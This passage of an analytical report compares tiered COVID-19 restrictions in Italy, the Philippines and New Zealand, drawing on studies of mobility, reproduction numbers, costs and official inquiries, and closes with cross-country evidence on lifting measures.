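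Yellow-zone restrictions worked as well as they did partly because Italy applied them where the virus was spreading more slowly. The published reductions in R imply that it started at about 1.2 in yellow provinces and between 1.3 and 1.4 in red ones. From a starting R of 1.35, the yellow-zone reduction would have left R between about 1.1 and 1.2, and infections would have kept growing.

Manica and colleagues projected that if R had stayed at its early-November value, Italy would have had 68,880 hospital admissions by 25 November. The actual number was 44,350, which implies that the zones prevented about 24,500. This estimate is probably too high because, without a comparison group like the one researchers built for England's tier 3, it includes the effect of everything that lowered R after 6 November. The baseline week fell only four to ten days after the last October restrictions began on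 26 October, so those restrictions may not yet have had their full effect. Immunity from new infections accounted for perhaps three percentage points of the fall in R. The same problems inflate the estimated cuts in R, and they matter most for the yellow zone, which had the smallest cut.

A survey by Tizzani and colleagues supports the ranking of the colours. From late December 2020 to April 2021, they asked a panel of about 1,600 people whom they had met in the past day. Participants averaged 3.56 contacts in yellow, 2.93 in orange and 2.58 in red, compared with about 18 in a survey before the pandemic. Tizzani and colleagues scaled down the virus's original R in line with these contacts and concluded that R was below 1 in every colour. That can't have been true throughout, because Italy had another wave in those months. The wave was driven by the Alpha variant, and their starting value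 for R predated it. The survey is therefore better evidence that stricter colours reduced contacts than that yellow was enough to keep R below 1.

### More movement as the months passed

Manica and colleagues noticed that people in red zones seemed to be moving more towards the end of November, but three weeks of data were too little to confirm this. In *Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions*, Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin (2022) examined the whole period from 6 November to 30 May. Their main measure was how many map squares, each about 600 metres across, Facebook users visited each day. They also used Google's data on time spent at home. They left out the Christmas period because holidays change how people move.

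Their model counts both the days since the zone system began and the days since a region last changed colour. This separates a nationwide drift from changes during a particular spell in yellow, orange or red.

Movement rose by 0.08 percentage points a day across the country, regardless of colour. While an area was red, movement rose by a further 0.16 points a day, but orange and yellow had no clear additional effect. Movement therefore rose by about one point over two weeks in yellow and about three points over two weeks in red. The total rate in red was nearly three times the general rate in the Facebook data and about twice the general rate in Google's. Delussu and colleagues summarise this as movement rising twice as fast in red. The results hardly changed when they allowed for local cases, hospital admissions or intensive-care admissions, so people were not simply responding to better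 news.

In the model, movement at the start of November's red zone was about 41% below normal in Abruzzo, the reference region, and movement in yellow was about 21% below. The general drift, though small each day, adds nearly 17 points over the seven months to the end of May. On these figures, a region entering red in late May would have had almost as much movement as a yellow region in early November. Some of the increase is probably seasonal, since people go out more in May than in November whatever the rules.

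More movement does not necessarily mean more infection. As in England, the phone data cannot show how risky people's contacts were, or whether people wore masks or opened windows. The data also come only from users who agreed to share their location. In Tizzani and colleagues' survey, the average number of contacts fell from 3.98 in the first round to 2.29 in the last, the opposite of what the phone data would suggest. But regions changed colour between rounds, and only 591 of the original participants or their replacements answered the last adult round, so the people who remained may have been unusually careful or tired of listing contacts. Delussu and colleagues did not estimate R, and their figures do not directly show the size of any lost effect on infections.

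### Whether fatigue explains it

Other countries showed a similar pattern. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) combined surveys from 14 countries with phone data from 124, covering March to December 2020, and adjusted for changes in the rules. By the sixth month after a country's first compulsory measure, avoidance of gatherings had fallen by 0.68 points on a five-point scale, and by the eighth it had recovered slightly, to 0.54 points below the start. Mask wearing rose by about one point over the same eight months. Of the two precautions, only the more demanding one declined, which is hard to explain by a general weariness of all rules.

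Petherick and colleagues treat "pandemic fatigue", a gradual loss of motivation to take precautions, as one of several possible causes of the decline in distancing. Another is financial need, but that should have made distancing fall fastest in poor countries, and it fell more steeply in rich ones. People may also have judged the risk to be lower, although adjusting for deaths and cases removed most of the late recovery in distancing but not the earlier decline. Enforcement may have weakened, or people may have learned to go out more safely, in which case some of the extra movement did little harm. Distancing lasted better in countries where more people say that most others can be trusted, perhaps because staying at home seems pointless if nobody else does.

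Evidence on the health effects is mixed. Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio (2021), in *Lockdown Fatigue*, followed 152 countries to the end of 2020 and found that tightening restrictions reduced deaths less after a country had already spent 120 days under strict ones. They found no significant difference in the effect on R, and the effect on movement weakened by an amount that could have been chance. If people had simply stopped obeying, both effects should have weakened noticeably. A given fall in movement also reduced deaths less after 120 strict days than before, which is a further reason not to treat movement as a fixed proxy for harm. Goldstein and colleagues suspect that fatigue spread to masks and distancing, and offer the alternative explanation that better testing, tracing and treatment left less for lockdowns to achieve. Petherick and colleagues' finding on masks counts against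 the first explanation.

The sharpest objections came from Britain, where officials had used the idea of fatigue to argue for delay. *Behavioral Fatigue* (Harvey, 2020) recounts that 681 behavioural scientists asked the government in March 2020 for its evidence that such fatigue existed, and received none. *Pandemic fatigue?* (Reicher and Drury, 2021) reports that about 90% of people in the UK still said they followed the rules on hygiene, distancing and masks most of the time. But only about 18% managed to self-isolate after infection or contact with a case. The paper concludes that the problem was practical rather than psychological. Isolation requires an income, enough space and someone to do the shopping. In New York, where the city provided money, hotel rooms, food and even pet care, compliance with self-isolation was as high as 95%.

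Their case is strong for self-isolation, but it doesn't rule out fatigue elsewhere. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* surveyed more than 34,000 people in Denmark and Germany and found that those who felt more fatigue followed fewer recommendations. In an online experiment in the same paper, increasing people's demotivation also reduced their intention to comply. By contrast, *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* followed 20,475 people in the Netherlands from December 2020 to March 2022 and found adherence mostly stable.

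Part of the disagreement is about what counts as adherence. Italians in the red zone could leave home for work, health and other certified reasons, so someone could make more of these trips in the third week than in the first without breaking a rule. Phone data would record the extra trips, but a survey about compliance would miss them. The phone data therefore show that Italians moved more over time, but not that they disobeyed the rules or were tired. The cause matters because shorter restrictions might help people who are worn out but would do nothing for someone who cannot afford to stay at home.

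### When the rule stays the same and behaviour drifts

A restriction can lose some of its effect even when the rule doesn't change, because people gradually do more of what it allows or find ways around it. England's second lockdown was weaker than similar rules in Wales, but in Italy behaviour changed over time within the same regions.

The further a tier pushes R below 1, the more of its effect it can lose before infections start growing again. A region with an R of 1.35 before the zones, typical of Italy's red provinces, needs a 26% cut to stop growth. If red cuts R by 40%, R falls to 0.81, and red can lose about a third of its effect before growth resumes. If orange cuts R by 33%, it can lose only about a fifth. Yellow has no margin in such a region. Where R started lower and yellow brought it to just under 1, a slight loss of effect would be enough for infections to start growing again.

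The effect of red-zone rules faded fastest, but it was also the largest to begin with. Over the 15-day minimum, the 41-point reduction in movement shrank by only about three or four points. Delussu and colleagues therefore suggest that strict measures for a fairly short time may still be the best way to reduce infections sharply, and they do not take their results as an argument for milder rules.

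## The Philippines: community quarantine grades and alert levels

The Philippines ranked its restrictions in four grades of "community quarantine". Metro Manila, the capital region of about 13 million people, spent 18 months under these grades, from March 2020 to September 2021. The government eased the region's restrictions three times and later brought back a strict grade each time. The milder grades may have been too weak, but the government may also have eased too soon or tested too little. The virus also changed during this period.

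### The four grades

The national Inter-Agency Task Force for the Management of Emerging Infectious Diseases (IATF) wrote the rules. The table follows the IATF's *Omnibus Guidelines on the Implementation of Community Quarantine in the Philippines* (2020), as they stood in July 2020. The strictest grade is on the left. A "modified" grade was a transition to the next grade down.

| | Enhanced | Modified enhanced | General | Modified general |
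|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons to leave home | Essentials and permitted work | The same, plus outdoor exercise | The same, plus outdoor non-contact sports | The same, plus other permitted activities |
| Public transport | None | None | Reduced capacity | Running, passengers one metre apart |
| Factories and offices | Essential industries; skeleton staff in some others | Half the staff in most | Half to all staff in factories, up to half in many offices | All staff |
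| Restaurants | Takeaway | Takeaway | Takeaway, with some exceptions | Half the seats |
| Religious gatherings | None | 5 people | 10 people | Half the venue's capacity |
| Cinemas and gyms | Closed | Closed | Closed | Half capacity |

In every grade, people under 21 or aged 60 and over, pregnant women and people with certain health conditions had to stay at home, with exceptions such as essential shopping and permitted work.

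The task force set each area's grade, and President Rodrigo Duterte announced the important changes. Mayors and governors carried out the rules and set curfews for people who were not travelling to work.

Police and soldiers enforced the restrictions. The task force's definition of the enhanced grade includes a "heightened presence of uniformed personnel", and police inspected travellers at checkpoints. Jiang, Laranjo and Thomas (2022), in *COVID-19 lockdown policy and heterogeneous responses of urban mobility*, note that people left for work from 4 am to avoid the delays. *The viral picture of well-being* describes arrests and fines to enforce mask and distancing rules. The guidelines urged officers to treat curfew violators humanely, but the People's Health Movement (2021), an advocacy network, points out that Duterte twice threatened martial law.

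### Strict quarantine and the first easing

Under the enhanced grade, trips in Metro Manila fell to 15% of normal, according to Jiang and colleagues, who used mobile-phone records to count morning trips to the country's 300 busiest towns and cities. Park, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Urban-Rural Disparities for COVID-19*, estimated that R in Manila fell from 2.50 in mid-March to 1.08 in mid-May, so infections were still growing slightly after two months of the strictest grade. The true R may have been a little lower, because the estimate relies on confirmed cases and testing was expanding. On 20 April the country could run only about 3,900 tests a day, according to WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) Situation Report 21* (2020), and new laboratories would have found infections that earlier testing missed.

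Metro Manila moved to the modified enhanced grade in mid-May and to the general grade in June. Nationwide, reported cases rose from 538 a day in mid-June to as many as 5,032 in early August, according to the University of the Philippines Manila (2020). GlobalSource Partners' *Back to mECQ* cites an estimate by the economist and congresswoman Stella Quimbo that the time Metro Manila's cases took to double fell from 35 days at the end of May to 23 days by 9 July. Wider testing probably accounts for some of the increase, but hospitals also filled up. Before the government tightened the rules in August, patients occupied 81% to 86% of the region's beds, the health department said in Garcia's *DOH sees less congestion at hospitals after Aug 4-18 MECQ*.

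Jiang and colleagues left out May and June because the phone records for those months had an irregularity they could not explain, so the data can't show how movement changed when restrictions were eased. In the remaining weeks up to September, the two strict grades together cut commuting by 47%, while the general and modified general grades each cut it by about 16%. A simpler version of their model, which leaves out the previous week's movement, gives 60% for the strict grades and 28% for each of the mild ones.

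In both versions, commuting was about the same in the two mild grades, although people could go to cinemas and gyms only in the mildest. The study counts trips between 4 am and 10 am on weekdays, so it would miss evening trips to restaurants. The two mild grades could therefore have had quite different effects on infections despite similar commuting.

### The August "timeout"

On the first weekend of August 2020, the Philippine College of Physicians and about 80 other medical groups warned that they could not cope and asked for a timeout. BenarNews' *Philippines* (2020) reports that Duterte gave in after an emergency meeting. Metro Manila and four nearby provinces returned to the modified enhanced grade from 4 to 18 August. A public appeal by doctors triggered the change, whereas Austin's system would have used a hospital-admissions threshold.

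OCTA Research, a group with members from the University of the Philippines, estimated that R fell from about 1.5 at the end of July to 1.1, as Magsino reported in *NCR's pandemic trend decreased after two-week MECQ, says expert*. A weekly report covered by GMA News shows a much smaller fall, from 1.19 in the first week of August to 1.14 in the second, but the stricter grade was already in force for most of that first week. Metro Manila still had about 3,000 new cases a day. Hospital occupancy fell to 76%, but the health department said it was too early to credit the lockdown because hospitals had also added beds and moved recovering patients to other facilities.

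OCTA wanted the restrictions to continue until the end of August, to push R below 1. The government eased them on 19 August, and R still fell below 1. ABS-CBN's *Metro Manila, Calabarzon see flattening of COVID-19 curve* gives OCTA's estimate as 0.95 in early September, with the share of positive tests down from 19% to 12%. Cases were still declining at the end of September, according to the Manila Bulletin (2020). The usual delay between a measure and its visible effect could explain a week or two of this decline, but not all of it.

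### The surges of 2021

The general grade then stayed in force for months. In January and February 2021, the Philippines averaged fewer than 1,800 cases a day, according to ABS-CBN's *Dissecting Data* (2021). Cases surged in March, and at the end of the month the government put Metro Manila and its neighbouring provinces back in the enhanced grade for two weeks. This time the rules allowed some public transport, so the strictest grade was milder than it had been in 2020.

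The table combines OCTA's estimates with official hospital data for Metro Manila. The figures are as reported by the Philippine Star (*Why 'NCR Plus' is shifting to Modified ECQ and what that means*, 2021), the Inquirer, SunStar, GMA News (*COVID-19 cases decreasing 'slowly'*), Current PH (*OCTA research*, 2021) and the Manila Bulletin (*Metro Manila COVID-19 cases per day 80% lower than during peak*, 2021).

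| 2021 | Grade | R | New cases a day | Intensive-care beds in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | General | 1.88 | – | – |
| Early April | Enhanced | 1.23 | 5,550 at the peak | 86% |
| Mid-April | Modified enhanced | – | 5,085 | 85% |
| 1 May | Modified enhanced | – | – | 70% |
| Mid-May | Modified enhanced, then general | 0.57 | 1,479 | 57% |
| 26 May | General, with extra limits | 0.53 | 1,099 | – |

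The government lifted the enhanced grade on 12 April, when intensive care was 86% full and R was apparently still above 1, partly because hospitals had promised more beds. OCTA had again asked for another week, and cases again fell after the step-down. By 7 June, patients occupied only 39.9% of the region's COVID-19 beds, according to WHO's *Philippines Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) Situation Report #78* (2021).

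OCTA's May values for R are probably too low, although cases were clearly falling. Cases fell by 27% in the week to 16 May, which implies an R of about 0.74 if the generation time is about a week.

The Delta variant caused the next surge. Metro Manila returned to the enhanced grade from 6 to 20 August (Aguilar, 2021, *What to expect during NCR pilot of granular lockdowns*).

### What the grades cost

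*Understanding chaos in COVID-19 and its relationship to stringency index* reports that the Philippine economy shrank by 9.5% in 2020, its worst result since the Second World War. A global recession contributed to that, so job losses are a better guide to the economic harm of each grade. DEPDev's *The April 2021 Labor Force Survey Results* (2021), from the government's planning department, reports that 8.7 million jobs were lost at the height of the quarantines in April 2020. When the strict grades returned to the capital area a year later, the country lost 2.1 million jobs between March and April. This figure overstates the effect of quarantine, because 0.6 million of those jobs were in agriculture, which could operate fully even in the strictest grade.

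Most of the lost jobs returned between the two strict periods, and in March 2021 employment was 2.8 million above its pre-pandemic level (DEPDev, 2021). Milder grades therefore seem to have led to far fewer job losses than strict ones, though household spending was still down 4.8% in the first quarter.

Employment figures leave out much of the harm from long partial restriction. Even in the general grade, a 15-year-old in Metro Manila was subject to a stay-at-home rule. *Understanding COVID-19 dynamics and the effects of interventions in the Philippines* (Caldwell, de Lara-Tuprio and colleagues, 2021) reports that schools in the worst-affected areas began closing in mid-March 2020 and that schools nationwide were still closed on 10 May 2021.

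### Numbered alert levels and small lockdowns

On 16 September 2021, the government replaced the grades in Metro Manila with five alert levels, and extended the new system to the whole country by late November. Level 5 kept the rules of the old enhanced grade, according to PortCalls (2021). Lower levels mainly restricted closed, crowded and close-contact settings. The health department set the level each week, while mayors could lock down a street, a building or a single house.

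Officials wanted to limit the economic damage, and they thought they knew where most cases were. The health department had found that 80% of Metro Manila's cases came from 11% to 30% of its *barangays*, the smallest administrative districts, according to Bulatlat. Guido David, a mathematician at OCTA, told ABS-CBN that small lockdowns could work against concentrated outbreaks, but he had seen no evidence that they worked when the virus was widespread. In some cities, at least 90% of barangays had new cases. Pasay City had tried small lockdowns in March 2021, but they had not prevented the surge that led to the enhanced grade.

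Two weeks into the pilot, the government's chief economic planner, Karl Chua, cited falling cases as evidence that it was working, as Galvez (2021) reported in *Neda backs expanded implementation of new alert level system, granular lockdowns*. The head of the Metro Manila authority also said reopening businesses had not harmed health. But Philippine Star's *2,774 families affected by NCR lockdowns* (2021) shows how small the lockdowns were. If those families averaged four or five people, the lockdowns covered about one resident in a thousand. They may have isolated some infectious households, but they can hardly explain a decline across the whole region.

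Neither official compared Metro Manila with similar places, though they could have, since the rest of the country kept the old grades until 20 October. The fall in cases suggests that the region could reopen somewhat without an immediate new surge, but the August lockdown, immunity from the Delta wave and vaccination may all have helped. The country was still far from safe. WHO's *Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report #87* (2021) recorded 73,459 new cases in the week to 10 October, with 69% of intensive-care beds occupied.

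### Why the strict grades came back

Easing too early is a good explanation for the first return. R in Metro Manila was about 1.08 in mid-May 2020, so almost any increase in contact would have sped up the epidemic. Cebu City stayed strict for a month in mid-2020 and, by David's account, brought R from 2 to below 1 and daily cases from 300 to 90. Talabis, Babierra and colleagues (2021), in *Local government responses for COVID-19 management in the Philippines*, also credit a longer, stricter quarantine for the relatively low number of deaths in Cebu's region. However, they picked out places with good results and then looked for reasons, so this is weak evidence. Early easing also cannot explain everything, because R seemed to be above 1 when restrictions were eased in August 2020 and April 2021 too, and cases fell both times.

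The general grade was too mild to contain the virus in June and July 2020, but cases fell under the same grade in September. If the August timeout cut R from 1.5 to 1.1 for two weeks and nothing else changed, the formula from the worked example gives a delay of about 11 days, but the actual respite lasted about six months.

Masks, distancing and hand-washing may account for part of the difference. Caldwell and colleagues estimated that these precautions reduced the chance of transmission per contact by 13% to 27%. That would lower an R of 1.19 to between 0.87 and 1.04, but would leave an R of 1.5 above 1. Whether these precautions are a sufficient explanation therefore depends on which estimate of R in early August is right. The model also can't confirm the timing, because the researchers assumed that compliance rose from minimal in mid-August to widespread in mid-November. Immunity was probably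 a smaller factor, since they estimated that only about 9% of the population had recovered from infection by February 2021.

The People's Health Movement blames the June resurgence on weak testing, tracing and isolation. The government missed most infections. Caldwell and colleagues put the detection rate at about 8%, although their data barely narrowed the wide range they had assumed. The high share of positive tests, 17% in August 2020 and 24% in April 2021, also suggests that many infections were missed. Contact tracers can do little about infections that nobody has found, so Metro Manila had only broad restrictions to rely on once cases began to rise. But testing was also weak during the long decline after August 2020, so weak testing does not explain why surges started when they did.

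New variants are the most likely reason for the returns of 2021. R reached 1.88 in March under a grade that had kept cases fairly low all winter, and officials blamed Delta for the summer surge. The evidence for March is thin. ABS-CBN reports that Philippine laboratories had sequenced only 7,213 samples in total by 9 May, of which 2,211 were variants. Without knowing how the laboratories chose the samples, nobody can work out how much of the rise in R came from the variants and how much from people mixing more after a quiet winter.

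## New Zealand: four alert levels used to eliminate the virus

New Zealand used its strictest level to eliminate the virus, then lifted almost every rule inside the country, whereas Metro Manila eased its restrictions each time while the virus was still spreading. For most of the next 14 months, New Zealand stayed at its mildest level, which allowed full stadiums and classrooms but kept the border closed to most foreigners.

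### The levels and their costs

The government announced four alert levels in March 2020. The Ministry of Justice lists their official names as Prepare, Reduce, Restrict and Lockdown. The estimates of R below come from *Early intervention is the key to success in COVID-19 control* (Binny, Baker and colleagues, 2021) and *Joint economic and epidemiological modelling of alternative pandemic response strategies* (2025). The 2025 paper also gives the costs, which are based on Treasury estimates from 2020.

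| Level | Main rules in 2020 | R | Cost per day (NZ$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Prepare | Border controls only | 2.4–2.5 | 34 |
| 2, Reduce | Schools and businesses open; gatherings of up to 100 | 1.7–1.8 | 59 |
| 3, Restrict | People mostly stay home; shops trade without customer contact; limited places in schools | 0.75–0.95 | 143 |
| 4, Lockdown | People leave home only for essentials; gatherings banned | 0.35 | 227 |

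Only the level 4 figure is a direct estimate from that first outbreak. By the time the government relaxed the rules, there were too few cases to measure R, so Binny and colleagues had to assume values for the lower levels. Their value for level 1, at least, matches estimates of how fast the virus spread when it returned in August 2020.

Cabinet weighed eight factors when choosing the level (Office of the Minister for COVID-19 Response, 2021), whereas Austin had used a single number. The Director-General of Health assessed whether an outbreak was contained and whether testing, contact tracing and hospitals could cope. Ministers also considered the economy, vulnerable groups, public attitudes and whether officials could put the rules into practice. Each decision included a date for the next review.

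### From level 4 to level 1

New Zealand went from level 2 to level 4 in four days, between 21 and 25 March 2020, when it had 315 reported cases. It stayed at level 4 for 33 days and moved to level 3 on 27 April. It moved to level 2 on 13 May, at first limiting gatherings to ten people and keeping schools and bars closed. Schools reopened on 18 May and bars on 21 May, and the limit on gatherings rose to 100 on 25 May. On 8 June, after 17 days without a new case, the government declared that local transmission had ended and moved to level 1.

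Binny and colleagues estimated that R fell from 1.8 before level 4 to 0.35 during it. *Model-free estimation of COVID-19 transmission dynamics from a complete outbreak* reconstructs who infected whom from contact-tracing records and gives a smaller fall, from 1.47 to 0.69. The 0.69 covers everyone who fell ill from the start of level 4 onwards, so it probably includes some infections from just before the lockdown. Reported cases fell from a peak of 89 a day in early April to one or none a day by mid-May. That fits an R of about 0.5, which is between the two estimates and well below the 0.76 of England's January 2021 lockdown. Contact tracers also helped reduce transmission by finding most new cases and isolating them quickly, often before they had symptoms.

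When the aim is elimination, a partial restriction can cost less per day but more in total, because infections fall more slowly. Suppose a government wants to cut infections to a thousandth of their starting number, and that a generation of infection lasts five days, as Binny and colleagues assumed. At level 4, with an R of 0.35, this takes 33 days, which happens to be how long level 4 lasted, and costs about NZ$7.5 billion based on the costs in the table. At level 3, with an R of 0.75, it takes 120 days and costs about NZ$17 billion. If R at level 3 is 0.95 instead, it takes almost two years.

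Starting level 4 early also mattered. When Binny and colleagues simulated the outbreak with level 4 beginning up to 20 days later, cases and deaths rose considerably and elimination became less likely. Changing the date of the border measures by a few days made far less difference.

### Why the benefit survived the step-down

Level 1 did almost nothing to slow the virus. With an R of about 2.4, even a few remaining infections could have grown into a large outbreak within weeks. The effect of the stricter levels lasted because hardly anyone, and probably no one, was left to infect others.

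The government could not be certain that the virus had been eliminated. *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (2025) puts the probability of elimination at 84% on 4 June, four days before the move to level 1. The stages within level 2 had reduced the risk by keeping gatherings small while the last infections died out.

The border rules remained. New Zealand had closed its border to almost everyone except citizens and residents on 19 March, and from 9 April it required every arrival to spend 14 days in a government-run quarantine facility. From 22 May to 11 August, all new cases were in these facilities. Neither the border rules nor the lockdown would have been enough alone. When Binny and colleagues simulated border controls without levels 3 and 4, the outbreak continued to grow because the virus was already spreading inside the country. Without quarantine, travellers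 would soon have brought the virus back.

The border stayed closed at level 1, which caused hardship. About 230,000 arrivals had gone through quarantine by June 2022, according to The Spinoff's *Covid-19 Royal Commission releases first report* (2024). Citizens abroad competed for places through a booking system that many called a cruel lottery, and some missed a parent's last days. The table's level 1 cost of NZ$34 million a day comes to about NZ$12 billion a year. Level 1 put no limits on domestic life, so most of that cost presumably came from the closed border and the world recession.

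### The Auckland outbreak of August 2020

On 11 August 2020, four people in Auckland tested positive for the virus with no known source of infection, the first such local cases in 102 days. At noon the next day, the government moved Auckland to level 3 and the rest of the country to level 2.

Before this lockdown R was about 2.4, so the restrictions and contact tracing had to cut it by at least 58% to make infections fall. They did, and New Zealand eliminated the virus again without using level 4. It did the same in February 2021, when Auckland spent three days at level 3 and then, after more cases, another week. This outbreak involved a new variant (COVID-19 Independent Continuous Review, Improvement and Advice Group, *Review of the Auckland February 2021 COVID-19 Outbreak*, 2023).

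A partial restriction was therefore enough to restore elimination, at least when it started within a day or so of the first known case. Early detection meant contact tracers had few chains of infection to follow. It also kept the restrictions short and mostly confined to one city, with little disruption elsewhere.

### Delta and the end of elimination

When Auckland had a case of the Delta variant on 17 August 2021, the whole country went to level 4 that night. New Zealand Cabinet's *COVID-19 Response* (2021) records that ministers initially planned to keep Auckland and the nearby Coromandel at that level for seven days and everywhere else for three. Auckland stayed at level 4 for five weeks, slightly longer than the whole country had in 2020.

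Level 4 worked in Wellington, where the outbreak ended at 17 cases. In Auckland, new infections peaked in late August, fell, then levelled off at 10 to 20 a day. The city had recorded 1,054 cases by 20 September. Most clusters were dormant, but new cases kept appearing in two groups of households in South Auckland, among people tracers had not identified as contacts. Tracers had more than 39,000 contacts to manage and were exhausted. In a government survey of 477 people, the share who were happy to get tested if unwell had dropped from 77% in August to 63%.

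The Delta variant probably mattered most. If Delta doubled R at every level, level 4 would have had an R of 0.7 instead of 0.35, and five weeks would have left about 8% of the initial infections instead of less than 0.1%. Level 3 would have had an R of 1.5 instead of 0.75. The rules were the same as in 2020, but level 3 could no longer contain an outbreak and level 4 could no longer end one quickly.

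Auckland moved to level 3 on the night of 21 September. The Director-General was confident that the outbreak was contained, though the ministers' paper warned that R would be higher if undetected cases remained. Auckland had recorded 2,793 cases by 28 October, according to the New Zealand Government's *Public health advice on Alert Level settings 28 October 2021* (2021). More of these came in the five weeks after the step-down than in the five weeks before it. Metro's *RIP the Elimination Strategy* (2021) suggests that historians may pick 22 September as the day it all went wrong. The timing fits, but cases had already stopped falling at level 4, so a few more weeks at that level might not have eliminated the virus.

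### Traffic lights and vaccination

Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern hinted at a change of approach on 4 October. Two weeks later Cabinet agreed to replace the alert levels and move from elimination to a strategy it called "minimise and protect" (New Zealand Cabinet, *Transition to the COVID-19 Protection Framework and the Auckland Alert Level Boundary*, 2021). In the meantime, Cabinet planned to ease level 3 in three stages. A New Zealand Cabinet paper shows that Auckland was still at the first stage on 1 November. The new system replaced the alert levels before the city reached the third stage.

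The new system began on the night of 2 December with three colours, red, orange and green. The government set each region's colour partly by its vaccination rate. The aim was now to limit illness while the virus circulated, so protection came from immunity instead of the closed border. When Delta arrived, under 20% of the population had been fully vaccinated, according to the opposition National Party. By the end of the year, more than 80% had.

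Binny, Lustig and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time estimation of the effective reproduction number of SARS-CoV-2*, attribute the changes in R during the Delta outbreak mainly to restrictions and vaccination. Because both were changing at once, the estimates cannot cleanly separate their effects. The studies of England's reopening had the same problem.

Ministers were more cautious about the change than their officials. The Whanganui Chronicle reports that the Ministry of Health at first thought some regions could start in green. Ardern put no region in green, and people could not travel freely in and out of Auckland until 15 December.

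### Deaths compared with other countries

Most New Zealanders eventually caught the virus, but most were vaccinated by then. The country recorded about 2.6 million cases by April 2024, in a population of just over five million, and nearly all of them came after the alert levels ended. The Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned reports in *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026) that COVID-19 caused or contributed to about 5,500 deaths, fewer per head than in comparable countries. Its first report (2024) found that hospitalisation and death rates were lower than in almost every other member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Hospitalisation peaked at about half the rate of the UK or the US, according to 1News (2024), and unusually few people died in care homes.

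A rough calculation shows how much the delay helped. Binny and colleagues assumed that the original virus would kill 0.88% of the people it infected in New Zealand, which had no vaccine at the time. At that rate, 2.6 million infections would have caused about 23,000 deaths. Vaccination explains only part of the difference from 5,500, because the Omicron variant, which caused most of the later cases, was milder and treatment had improved. According to the Royal Commission's first report, the vaccines saved an estimated 6,500 lives.

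Comparisons between countries have weaknesses too. New Zealand is an island country that had few infections when it locked down, and a government without those advantages could not have expected the same result from the same levels. England had so many infections when its January 2021 lockdown began that eliminating the virus would have taken roughly a year at the rate infections fell.

### The Royal Commission's findings

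In the first of its two reports, the Royal Commission called the alert levels a "world-leading and innovative communication and policy tool" and found that lockdowns were central to eliminating the virus. New Zealand's lockdowns were strict but short by international standards, at least until Auckland's last one. The Commission also thought that a stronger public health system could have prevented some lockdowns.

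The Commission's main criticism was that the government did not make the best use of the "breathing room" it had gained from June 2020 to August 2021. Officials were too busy with daily decisions to plan an exit from elimination or prepare for a variant that would defeat it. They were also slow to vaccinate Māori and Pacific communities. A faster rollout in those communities would have saved lives and probably shortened the final lockdown. Chris Hipkins, the minister responsible at the time, told the Commission that the government had needed a separate group to think further ahead.

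A new coalition government ordered a second phase of the inquiry, with new commissioners, to look at February 2021 to October 2022. Their conclusions were broadly similar to those of the first phase. They found that most decisions were considered and appropriate, but that the government adapted its settings too late for the new variants. RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026) reports their finding that officials should have started work on an alternative to elimination much earlier in 2021. When ministers decided to replace the alert levels, the traffic light system was not ready, and Auckland had to wait.

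The Auckland lockdown lasted 107 days across levels 3 and 4. The first report considered this length justified because it gave Māori and Pacific people more time to get vaccinated, though it noted that two Australian states had ended lockdowns at lower vaccination rates without a resulting rise in cases. The second report found that the lockdown went on longer than necessary. However, according to The Spinoff's *Covid-19 inquiry makes final findings on spending, mandates and lockdowns*, its commissioners found it hard to attribute overall outcomes to the four to six weeks in October and November when restrictions might have been milder, and thought ministers might have made much the same decisions even with better information.

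The current government reads the findings more severely. The New Zealand Government's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026) states that restrictions lasted longer than needed "against public health advice". For the lockdown itself, the clearest example is Cabinet's decision in September 2021 to keep Auckland at level 4 for longer than the Director-General had recommended, by four days according to Gabel (2026), in *Ardern responds to criticism from Royal Commission's final report into Covid response*, or five according to The Spinoff. Ministers wanted more testing first, and their caution looks reasonable given what happened at level 3. The more serious failing is that weeks were lost because no alternative was ready, and the lack of advice in those weeks was as much the problem as any advice ministers ignored.

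Both reports found that Cabinet gave more attention to health than to social and economic effects. People missed cancer screening, children missed vaccinations, and school attendance fell. In Auckland, the wage subsidy and other payments kept businesses going, but people lost patience. "We lost the room in Auckland," Hipkins later said, according to the Shepparton News. The Treasury's estimate of the pandemic's total cost, NZ$66 billion, is a poor measure of what the alert levels cost. The Commission found that more than half of the main NZ$60 billion recovery fund was spent on things not directly related to the pandemic.

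The Commission recommended that any future government present elimination as temporary from the start, and that Parliament pass a law setting out pandemic powers and their limits. In July 2026 the government accepted, at least in part, all 63 recommendations from the two reports, but it decided against a separate pandemic law and will review the Health Act instead.

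## What lifting restrictions did across many countries

The worked example of a region with an R of 1.3 assumed that lifting a restriction fully reverses its effect, so R returned to 1.3 as soon as the lockdown ended. The four national histories are a poor test of this assumption, because new variants, school holidays and vaccines kept changing R at the same time as the rules. Studies that compare many countries average out some of these other influences.

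### Imposing and lifting the same measure

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *The temporal association of introducing and lifting non-pharmaceutical interventions*, combined daily estimates of R with a record of government policies in 131 countries from January to July 2020. They split the countries' histories into 790 phases during which no rule changed. For each of the first 28 days of a phase, they divided that day's R by R on the last day of the previous phase. A ratio of 0.9 means that R had fallen by 10% since the rules changed. They used a regression to estimate how much of the change was associated with imposing each of eight measures and how much with lifting it.

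Public Health Ontario's review of the study (2021) lists the change in R by day 28 for each measure, and the table shows the seven domestic ones. The last column gives the percentage rise that would cancel each cut. The rise is larger than the cut because it starts from a lower R. For example, after a 24% cut, R has to rise by 32% to return to its original level.

| Measure | Change in R after imposing it | Change in R after lifting it | Rise that would cancel the cut |
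|---|---|---|---|
| School closure | −15% | +24% | +18% |
| Workplace closure | −13% | +1% | +15% |
| Ban on public events | −24% | +21% | +32% |
| Ban on gatherings of more than ten | −3% | +25% | +3% |
| Public transport closure | −1% | +4% | +1% |
| Stay-at-home order | −3% | +11% | +3% |
| Limits on internal movement | −7% | +13% | +8% |

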